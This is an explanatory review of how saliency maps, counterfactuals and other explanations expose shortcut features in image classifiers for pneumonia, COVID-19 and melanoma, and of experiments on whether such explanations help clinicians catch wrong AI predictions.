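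Both programs can find only features that a language model can name and an image generator can draw, such as a beach or a crosswalk. An agent that works with generated scenes might never test for the blue borders in the aeroplane pictures, which came from the software that prepared them. Li and colleagues add that their agent inherits the associations its language model has learned, and that it did less well when a planted preference contradicted common associations. Grouping saliency maps doesn't depend on prior expectations, so the two approaches could complement each other.

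### Training with corrected explanations

A developer can also try to correct the explanation instead of repairing the data. If a map marks the background, the developer tells the program it is irrelevant, and the program trains the classifier to ignore it. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on 1,830 photographs, each showing one person whom a researcher had labelled male or female.

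The first method, CAIPI, makes copies of a photograph in which the irrelevant area has altered colours and contrast, and adds them to the training data with the same label. It works like pasting the tag onto every category, since it makes the irrelevant area a less reliable guide to the label. The second method, "right for the right reasons" or RRR, changes the quantity that training minimises:

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd} \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

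The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if picture $n$ has label $k$ and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for the rest, so this term penalizes the network whenever a small change to an irrelevant pixel would alter its prediction. The third term keeps the parameters small, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each penalty.

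The table shows some of the results. The last column is the share of the saliency map's total value that lies outside the person.

| Training | Accuracy | Map outside the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 74% |
| CAIPI, one copy per picture | 75.4% | 70% |
| CAIPI, five copies per picture | 66.1% | 58% |
| RRR | 71.1% | 67% |
| Both methods, one copy per picture | 73.3% | 51% |

The areas highlighted in the maps shifted towards the person, but accuracy usually fell. Only two of the 22 corrected versions were more accurate than the original, and the best was ahead by less than one percentage point, or about two of the 257 test pictures. The lower accuracy isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. A background that went with one gender in training probably did in the test too, so a classifier that ignores it loses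 a useful clue.

The study can't show whether developers would give good corrections, because a program generated the corrections from exact outlines of each person. Those outlines included clothing, so a classifier that judged gender by a skirt or a tie would have received no correction. The last column of the table is also a weak test of whether the repair worked. Satriani and colleagues trained the classifiers to depend less on the background, then judged the result with saliency maps, which can change without a matching change in what the classifier uses. A more direct test would put the same person in front of several backgrounds and count how often the label changes.

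## What have feature checks found in medical image classifiers?

When a hospital adopts another hospital's classifier, the patients, the scanners and the staff's habits all change at once. Accuracy often falls, but with so many changes, the fall alone doesn't show which feature the classifier had relied on. Researchers have used explanations to look for that feature in classifiers for pneumonia, COVID-19 and skin cancer.

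### Why medical pictures invite shortcuts

An X-ray shows signs of how a hospital handled a patient as well as signs of disease. A technician places a metal token in the corner to mark left or right, and hospitals use different tokens. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) also describes chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung). In one large public collection, many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" already show a tube. A classifier that learned to detect tubes could do well at any hospital that uses them and still miss untreated emergency patients.

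Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) notes that close-ups of skin taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, can include ruler markings, while ordinary photographs more easily capture body hair and clothing. If doctors measure suspicious moles more often than harmless ones, a ruler in the image becomes a good predictor of cancer.

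Hospital routine easily links such features to the label. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's pictures with inverted colours. Among patients who had portable X-rays, pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A network that Zech and colleagues trained to tell the two departments apart made no mistakes on 6,254 test pictures. The researchers noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the pictures by hand. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that adding data does not necessarily help, and more pictures from these two departments would only repeat the link.

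### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest radiographs from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random picture with the disease gets a higher score than a random picture without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

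A network trained on pictures from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new pictures from the two hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. It also did worse on each of its own hospitals separately, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. It could do better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai pictures had the label "pneumonia", against 1.2% of the NIH pictures. As a result, 91% of all the pneumonia pictures came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the others came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai picture the same high score and every NIH picture the same low one. Its AUC is the average of those two shares:

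$$\frac{0.91 + 0.80}{2} \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues tried this rule on the test pictures and got 0.861.

A classifier could follow the same rule if it could recognise the hospital. A separate network identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH pictures and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Class activation maps for this network showed hot spots on the metal tokens in the corners. But on average, about 36 of the 49 cells in the map's grid were each enough to identify an NIH picture with at least 95% confidence, so the network could still have recognised the hospital with the token cropped out.

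These maps explain the network that recognises hospitals, so they can't show that the pneumonia classifier used the same features. Zech and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment that varied only how common pneumonia was in the training data from each hospital. Each training set drew on 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of the total had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
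|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The classifier did better at those hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease, while in Indiana it did best with equal rates. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the pictures there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the classifier was using the hospital's identity. Most of the case against this classifier therefore came from performance tests. The maps identified a feature that a person could recognise, the token, and provided evidence that removing it would not be enough.

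### COVID-19 and the markers on the film

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs. They often took the positive and negative images from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt and audited such classifiers. Their first dataset combined 408 radiographs from an online collection, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 from the NIH. Their second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, and they expected it to contain fewer shortcuts.

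The classifier reached an AUC of 0.992 on new pictures from the first dataset but only 0.76 on the Spanish pictures, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. When DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first dataset, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Taking the positive and negative pictures from the same region had evidently not removed the shortcuts. For example, the X-ray beam passed from front to back in 58% of the pictures in the Spanish COVID-19 collection and in 5% of those in the negative collection.

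The fall had other possible causes. For instance, the cropped figures may have shown unusually clear cases, while some of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but no visible signs in the lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish picture as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and it also remained when they used simpler networks. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says changing the architecture had a limited effect, while changing the data had a large one.

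The saliency maps, which averaged integrated gradients over many baselines, suggested which parts of the images the classifiers were using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm, or arrows drawn on published figures. Replacing the 10% of pixels that the maps ranked highest changed the output much more than replacing random pixels did.

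The researchers then tested the markers directly by exchanging them between a positive and a negative picture. The negative picture's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only about four of 1,000 exchanges of random patches of the same size raised it by more. The positive picture's probability fell from over 99.99% to 98.8%, a small drop but larger than any from the random exchanges. In another picture, moving the shoulders up to the top corners raised the probability several hundredfold, though it stayed below 1%. These tests on individual pictures show that markers and shoulder position can affect the output, but they don't measure how often either one decides the label.

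DeGrave and colleagues also trained an image generator to make negative radiographs resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The generator had learned how the two collections differ, not how the classifiers work. However, the classifiers usually switched their labels when given the altered radiographs, so the changes included features that the classifiers used.

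Testing at another hospital showed that the classifiers had a problem, and the maps and edits identified some of the causes. The maps were also useful because a good result at another hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a classifier can use it at both and keep its accuracy. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from signs of the disease, but this is an inference, since they did not measure how much of the performance at the new hospital came from shortcuts that still worked there.

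A map of the regions that mattered to a prediction can miss a property of the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* therefore tests the data, using a network to detect one suspected shortcut. If the network can tell positive from negative images better than chance, the shortcut is present. This test found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early COVID-19 collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Attribution methods failed to reveal a similar property, blur, when Adebayo and colleagues planted it.

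Many researchers still publish a heatmap without taking these further steps. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025. Most used an explanation method such as Grad-CAM, but few tested the classifier on data from elsewhere, and in most, no radiologist or other specialist evaluated the heatmaps.

### Skin cancer, with dermatologists reading the explanations

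Saliency maps are especially poorly suited to skin lesions. A dermatologist may look at how dark a mole is, how many colours it has and whether its pigment forms an irregular network, all in the same patch of skin. Su-In Lee, who worked on the COVID-19 audit and a later audit of skin classifiers, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that saliency maps cannot capture such overlapping textures and tones.

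For the skin audit in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual explanations instead. They examined five classifiers that separate melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps that anyone could use, and a third was an early version of a product later approved in Europe. The other two were a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier and a model built like the winner of a 2020 competition.

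In earlier performance tests, none of the five classifiers did satisfactorily on the only set of pictures that the researchers knew was absent from all the training data. That set includes a wide range of skin tones and some rare diseases, either of which could make it difficult, so the poor results did not show which image features the classifiers relied on.

The researchers trained a separate image generator for each combination of classifier and picture type (dermatoscope close-ups or ordinary photographs). Each generator produced two versions of every picture, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. An earlier form of the technique could also change details that had no effect on the classifier, so the researchers altered the training to discourage this. Mistakes that a generator makes in every picture appear in both versions, so they don't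 show up as differences when the two are compared.

Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of these pictures without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. They recorded which version looked more like melanoma and which attributes differed. The researchers counted an attribute as pushing the classifier towards "malignant" if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one.

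All five classifiers used some of the same evidence as dermatologists. Darker pigment was the most common difference for every classifier, and it pushed towards "malignant" except when a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs was given dermatoscope pictures. But pink skin around the lesion and hair also each influenced at least one classifier. Allen School quotes DeGrave as saying that pinkness may come from the lighting, and that one classifier responded to darker pictures and cooler colours. Roxana Daneshjou, another member of the team, suggested to Stanford HAI that a training set might have contained many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin.

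Feature checks help to separate errors that count equally in a performance test. A false alarm over a very dark but harmless mole is a reasonable mistake, since a dermatologist would probably have ordered a biopsy too. One caused by the colour of the light needs a remedy, such as training on pictures taken in varied lighting.

The counts don't measure how much each attribute matters. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a change people can barely see may have a large effect on the output, and the dermatologists would seldom record it. The counts also depend on what the generator tends to change and which attributes are common in the images. A pair of images may differ in several ways at once, so checking whether hair affects the output still requires a test that changes only the hair.

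### Can a map warn about a single wrong prediction?

Each of these audits used many pictures to judge a classifier. A doctor usually has one picture, one label and perhaps one map, and must decide whether to believe the label. The map is meant to help by looking wrong when the label is wrong.

Earlier benchmarks measured how well saliency maps locate what a radiologist would mark. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun and colleagues concluded that a variety of methods "did not pass several key criteria for utility and robustness" (quoted by Pazzani and colleagues). In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues found that maps located findings less accurately than radiologists did. These results don't show whether the map or the classifier is at fault, but DeGrave and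 colleagues suspected the classifier.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether the maps give such a warning. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on NIH radiographs, then ran both on 25,554 test pictures from the NIH, Stanford Hospital in California and two Hanoi hospitals treated as one site. For each picture, the models decided whether up to 12 findings were present, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model. When a model reported a finding, it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the model and the site, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

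The first test checked whether the Grad-CAM maps marked the right location for 520 findings at Stanford. The brightest point of the map fell inside the outline that radiologists had drawn for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. Results varied greatly between findings. The convolutional network's brightest point fell inside the outline in 96% of cases of an enlarged heart at the NIH, but in only 5% of cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi.

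To look for errors, Chapagai and colleagues needed a single number for each map that a computer could calculate without knowing the right answer. They used what they call anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total value inside the chest}}{\text{share of the picture that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of the picture and contains 93% of the map's total value, $E$ is 0.93/0.60, or 1.55. A map spread evenly over the whole picture has an $E$ of 1. Dividing by the area accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

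If good maps went with correct labels, $E$ would be higher for correct reports than for false ones. The researchers compared $E$ with the model's confidence, which is how far the output was above the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives the results for the convolutional network. The first two columns of figures show the chance that a random correct report scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 means no information. The last column shows how this chance changed when the researchers added enrichment to an error detector that they had calibrated at the NIH. The detector already used confidence and the agreement between the outputs for the picture and its mirror image.

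| Site | Confidence | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

With the transformer, every change was between 0 and +0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site, and the same limit held for findings that the models had not reported.

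In Hanoi, enrichment alone gave some information about the convolutional network's errors, but adding it made the detector worse. At the NIH, maps more concentrated on the chest had gone with slightly more errors after adjusting for confidence, so the detector had learned to treat concentration as a weak sign of error. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps went with fewer errors. LIME and SHAP maps of the same network shifted in the same direction between the two sites, so the change was not specific to Grad-CAM.

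The likely reason is that the results combine different findings. Suppose maps for an enlarged heart are always more concentrated than maps for pneumonia. If the model's predictions of an enlarged heart are more reliable than its predictions of pneumonia at one hospital but less reliable at another, concentration will predict correctness in opposite directions at the two hospitals, even if it doesn't help identify which pneumonia predictions are wrong. The data fit this explanation, since enrichment was close to useless within most single findings at both sites. Noisier labels at the NIH may also have contributed.

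A false report can have a sensible map. The convolutional network's class activation map only shows how the class score is distributed over the image, and a confident false report is usually based on something in the chest, just as a correct one is. The maps had also passed the test with scrambled weights, but they were still not useful for finding errors.

Enrichment is a coarse measure, however. A map that marks the heart when the model reports a lung problem counts as fully inside the chest, but a radiologist might notice the mismatch. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps or try methods designed for transformers. They cite Zain and colleagues, who compared maps of the Hanoi pictures with the boxes radiologists had drawn and concluded that overlap should not count as evidence of a correct diagnosis.

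Recalibrating the detector with labelled pictures from each site did not help with false reports either, but it improved detection of missed findings. The gains were 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. A map may therefore contain some information about errors, but a hospital would need its own labelled cases to use it.

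### Checking a classifier and checking a prediction

Maps can help to expose a bad classifier and still fail to expose a bad prediction, partly because weak evidence adds up over many pictures. Suppose that maps mark the metal token in 60% of pictures if a classifier relies on it, and in 40% if it doesn't. One map that marks the token multiplies the odds of reliance by only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If 60 maps out of 100 mark it, and the pictures are independent, the odds grow by a factor of

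$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{60} \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{40} = 1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$$

For this calculation, the developer needs to know how often the maps mark the token when the classifier works properly, and the calculation can't correct for a method that marks every token regardless of the model. But the developer can swap the tokens and measure the effect, as in the COVID-19 audit. A doctor with one patient has only the factor of 1.5, and the next patient's map adds no evidence about this one.

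The doctor also has a different question, which is whether the label on a particular image is wrong. A classifier that relies on a hospital's token will often be right at the hospital where the token is associated with the disease, so a map that marks the token is better evidence of a bad reason than of a wrong label. A classifier that looks only at the lungs can still mistake a harmless shadow for pneumonia, and someone has to judge the shadow to know that the label is wrong.

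The model's confidence is a more useful warning of false reports than enrichment, although it is also far from reliable. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the convolutional network's reports in Hanoi, the share of false ones fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3%, and at the NIH selecting by enrichment slightly increased the share of false reports. Moving the model between hospitals also made its thresholds for reporting a finding unsuitable. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected under 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42% at the NIH, even though it still ranked pictures with the condition above those without it fairly well. Chapagai and colleagues therefore recommend that a hospital use its labelled pictures to reset the thresholds and confidence scores before calibrating a check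 based on maps.

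## Do explanations help clinicians decide?

A hospital that has reset a classifier's thresholds must still choose what to show its doctors with each label. It could add a confidence score, a saliency map, similar cases or a written explanation, or show the label alone. Clinicians have definite preferences, but the options they like do not always improve their decisions.

### What clinicians ask for

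Khan, Adams and colleagues surveyed 47 neurosurgeons in 12 countries for *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026). The surgeons looked at a program that outlines important structures during surgery on the pituitary, a gland close to the carotid arteries. The program does segmentation, which labels each part of a picture instead of the whole, but as with a classifier, users have to decide when to believe the output. The surgeons rated five displays that could accompany the outlines.

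| Display | What it shows | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | How sure the program is about each part of an outline | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | One percentage for each structure | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the scene resembles the training pictures | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training pictures | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | The regions that mattered most to the program | 3.62 |

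The surgeons also ranked both certainty displays and the similarity score significantly higher than the outlines alone, but not the saliency map or the nearest neighbours. One wrote of the saliency map, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another complaint was that the map marked the most obvious borders, while the danger in surgery lies in the areas between structures.

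Surgeons also had problems with the certainty displays. One asked about the score, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Some found the certainty map too cluttered for live surgery, and others did not want to look away from the camera picture to read numbers.

Everyone judged the same still frame, and the researchers had drawn the displays by hand with invented values. The ratings therefore show which kinds of information surgeons think they would want, but not whether a real certainty map would correctly identify where the program is likely to fail. The researchers also offered participants authorship, which may have attracted people who already favoured the project.

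*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten nuclear medicine radiologists each assessed how far lung cancer had spread in three patients. They gave their own answer, then could revise it after seeing an AI recommendation and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a heatmap for one patient, a plot of features for another and a decision tree for the third. All ten said they would be more likely to adopt a system with heatmaps than one without explanations. Nine said the same of feature plots and eight of decision trees, though one radiologist was less willing to adopt a system with decision trees.

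This support is weaker evidence than it looks. A consultant radiologist had prepared the explanations from real reports, so they made clinical sense, which a computed map might not. The participants' initials all match those of the paper's co-authors. The researchers tested usefulness by comparing the ratings with 1, the lowest point on the scale, so any higher rating counted in the explanations' favour. In about 30 readings, only one radiologist changed the stage after seeing an explanation.

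Six of the radiologists ranked heatmaps first, whereas the neurosurgeons rated them last, possibly because the radiologists' three options did not include a certainty display. A tumour's location also largely determines its stage, so a heatmap may have contained more of the information the radiologists needed.

Neither study measured how often clinicians want an explanation at work. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, came closer by asking 35 neurosurgeons, for each scan, whether they wanted one. Twenty-three said yes for fewer than 30% of their scans, including five who never did, and three said yes every time. The neurosurgeons were more likely to want an explanation when the AI disagreed with them. Similarly, Spillner and colleagues' participants took longer over their final choice when the AI disagreed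 with them.

### When the AI is wrong

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a bad model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes their experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants reviewed the cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

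Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The researchers then showed each participant three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from models they had deliberately biased. One of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the X-rays.

With the standard model, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.5 to 5.2 and 2.0 to 6.9, overlap heavily, so the heatmaps may not have caused the difference. With the biased models, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The estimated benefit of heatmaps in these cases was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, which is not statistically significant. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate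 than they were without AI.

Saliency maps should have worked well in these cases. In one example, the model had responded to signs of age, such as low bone density, and the heatmap marked bones instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who did not have it. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand an explanation before they can use it to reject a prediction. A doctor who sees highlighted ribs may not realise that the model is estimating the patient's age.

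The results also show how common such bad predictions could be before the AI did more harm than good. If a share $q$ of predictions came from biased models and the rest from the standard one, the gains and losses without heatmaps would cancel when

$$2.9(1-q) = 11.3q$$

This gives a $q$ of about 20%. With heatmaps, the equation is $4.4(1-q) = 9.1q$, which gives a $q$ of about 33%. Heatmaps would make the system somewhat safer if these averages were exact, but their effect is too uncertain to rely on that.

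A smaller experiment found that explanations had no protective effect on accuracy. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to label each of 18 photographs of children's faces with one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected", then to answer again after seeing the AI's probabilities. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw saliency maps and importance scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong about a third of them.

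| Participants and type of advice | Change in accuracy with AI alone | Change with AI and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Hospital clinicians, biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |
| Geneticists, correct predictions | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Geneticists, wrong predictions | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |

The geneticists' confidence did fall more after wrong predictions when they had maps, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.06 without them. The maps may have made some people hesitate, but they kept hardly anyone from adopting the wrong answer.

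In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a model that was wrong even more often. It had performed well on its original test images but was right about only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked for injuries or disease in X-rays of the arm and hand. They saw a heatmap, then the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. This feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students examined abnormal X-rays. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study. Some may have noticed that it was unreliable without being able to tell which of its answers to reject.

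### What a map adds to a label

Jin and colleagues used 25 brain scans to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the AI's label. Neurosurgeons decided whether each scan showed a lower-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour, or a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma. They answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's label, and a final time after seeing a SmoothGrad map. The researchers had tested 16 attribution methods and chosen SmoothGrad because its maps were the most faithful to the model. The model classified 88% of the scans correctly.

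| | Alone | With the AI's label | With the label and a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 576 of 670 | 612 of 670 | 616 of 670 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 50 of 89 | 42 of 89 | 43 of 89 |

The AI's label improved accuracy significantly, but the further gain from the map was not significant (p = 0.35). After seeing the map, neurosurgeons changed 13 of 759 answers, nine for the better and four for the worse. When the AI was wrong, its label led neurosurgeons to abandon eight correct answers, and the map recovered only one of these on balance.

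Jin and colleagues think the maps failed because they gave no explicit reason and described no clinical feature that would help a doctor recognise an error. Since they had selected the most faithful method available, the result suggests greater faithfulness alone would not solve the problem.

The experiment does have a weakness. The map always came last, when people had already answered twice and may have been reluctant to change again. The researchers had also calculated the number of participants they needed from the expected effect of the label, which was large. Detecting a small effect takes far more data. Suppose that two separate groups make independent decisions, with an accuracy $p$ of about 0.88. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs roughly

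$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

decisions. A difference of five percentage points requires about 660 decisions per group, and a difference of one point about 16,600. Asking the same people to decide with and without the map reduces the number needed, but the calculation shows why a study of this size can't rule out a small benefit.

Clinicians can also make worse decisions when they see a map. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested 28 clinicians who work on breast cancer, most of them radiologists. The clinicians classified ten breast images as healthy, benign or malignant without AI, then ten more with each of four versions of an AI system.

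| What the AI showed | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 73.6% |
| Label and probabilities | 74.1% |
| Label, probabilities and location of the tumour | 66.3% |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% |

The falls of about seven points were statistically significant, although clinicians did better with every version than without AI. Their trust in the AI did not differ significantly from their trust with the label alone. With the most detailed version, they rated the AI's answers as less accurate than with the label alone and agreed with them less. They also found that version harder to understand and took longer to decide. But when the tumour's location was first added and their own accuracy fell, they rated the AI's accuracy almost the same as with the label alone.

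The added detail may not account for the whole decline. Everyone used the four versions in the same order, so tiredness or harder pictures near the end could also have lowered accuracy. The outlines came from a network that locates tumours, and they show where the system detects a tumour but not why it classifies the tumour as benign or malignant. A wrong outline gave clinicians a second error to deal with.

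### The evidence from 51 studies

The experiments use different scans, diseases and kinds of clinician. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies published up to November 2025 in which health professionals evaluated explanations. The table shows the results of studies that measured each outcome directly. "Safety" means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice.

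| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations usually increased trust, but few studies tested whether the extra trust was deserved, and only two of those found a clear benefit.

The favourable figure for decisions needs correcting because Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeon study as a positive result, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. Most of that rise came from the AI's label, and the further rise after the map was shown was not significant. Because the count mixes the effect of AI with the effect of explanations, it can't show how often explanations improve decisions.

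For *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (2020), Carlile, Hurt and colleagues installed an AI tool in two emergency departments in California early in the pandemic and surveyed physicians about 202 chest X-rays. In 41 responses (20%), the physician said the tool had contributed to a decision. Twelve of these mentioned the treatment plan and six the final diagnosis. The review by Ud Din and colleagues also describes this study differently from the original paper, reporting that emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw heatmaps in routine use. The study did not compare diagnoses.

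The survey shows that physicians sometimes used the tool, but without a control group it can't show whether the tool improved their decisions. The heatmap was the AI's output, with colours showing the estimated probability of pneumonia at each point of the X-ray, so the survey also didn't test an explanation in the usual sense.

The median study in the review had only ten clinicians, and 33 of the 51 had ten or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and eight at low risk. These ratings add up to 52 rather than 51, so at least one number is wrong, but an error of one would not change the impression that most of the research is weak.

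Larger studies outside the review's main count gave no better results for heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues cite *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography experiment that collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists. Heatmaps, with or without numerical descriptions, did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. A colleague had drawn the heatmaps by hand, so a poor attribution method does not explain this result. In an eye-tracking experiment, physicians did not look at explanations more when the AI's advice was unsafe.

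Ud Din and colleagues found better results for explanations that prompt a comparison. In a study with 16 clinicians, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases. In another, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, and they became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. These are the two positive safety results in the table. Prompting a comparison makes sense, because a person who sees only arguments for the AI's label has to think of the objections alone. But 26 people in two experiments are too few to settle whether it works.

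The review's strongest study of counterfactual explanations also provides little evidence about doctors because, as Ud Din and colleagues note, its 118 participants were not medical experts. Counterfactuals produced more understanding, trust and satisfaction among them than LIME or LRP maps did. In one study of prostate scans, ten radiologists rated saliency maps poorly. In another, with seven radiologists, an interactive concept-based explanation improved understanding, trust and the accuracy of their scores. Both prostate studies were small, and their designs differed.

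### Written reasons in diagnosis

A written explanation can name the feature that a saliency map leaves the reader to guess. For example, a program could write that there is fluid at the base of a lung instead of colouring that area. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text, can easily produce such sentences, but a plausible sentence may misdescribe the scan or how the model reached its prediction.

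In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 healthcare practitioners examine chest X-rays with an AI that explained its advice using saliency maps, written reasons or both. They varied whether the advice and explanations were correct. Written reasons led to significant overreliance on the AI, but adding saliency maps reduced it.

This improvement probably occurs because the map shows clinicians where to check. If the text mentions fluid on the left and the map marks the right shoulder, a clinician can see that something has gone wrong. With text alone, the clinician has to find the evidence for a specific claim in the text. This is a reason to pair the two, whether or not either one accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

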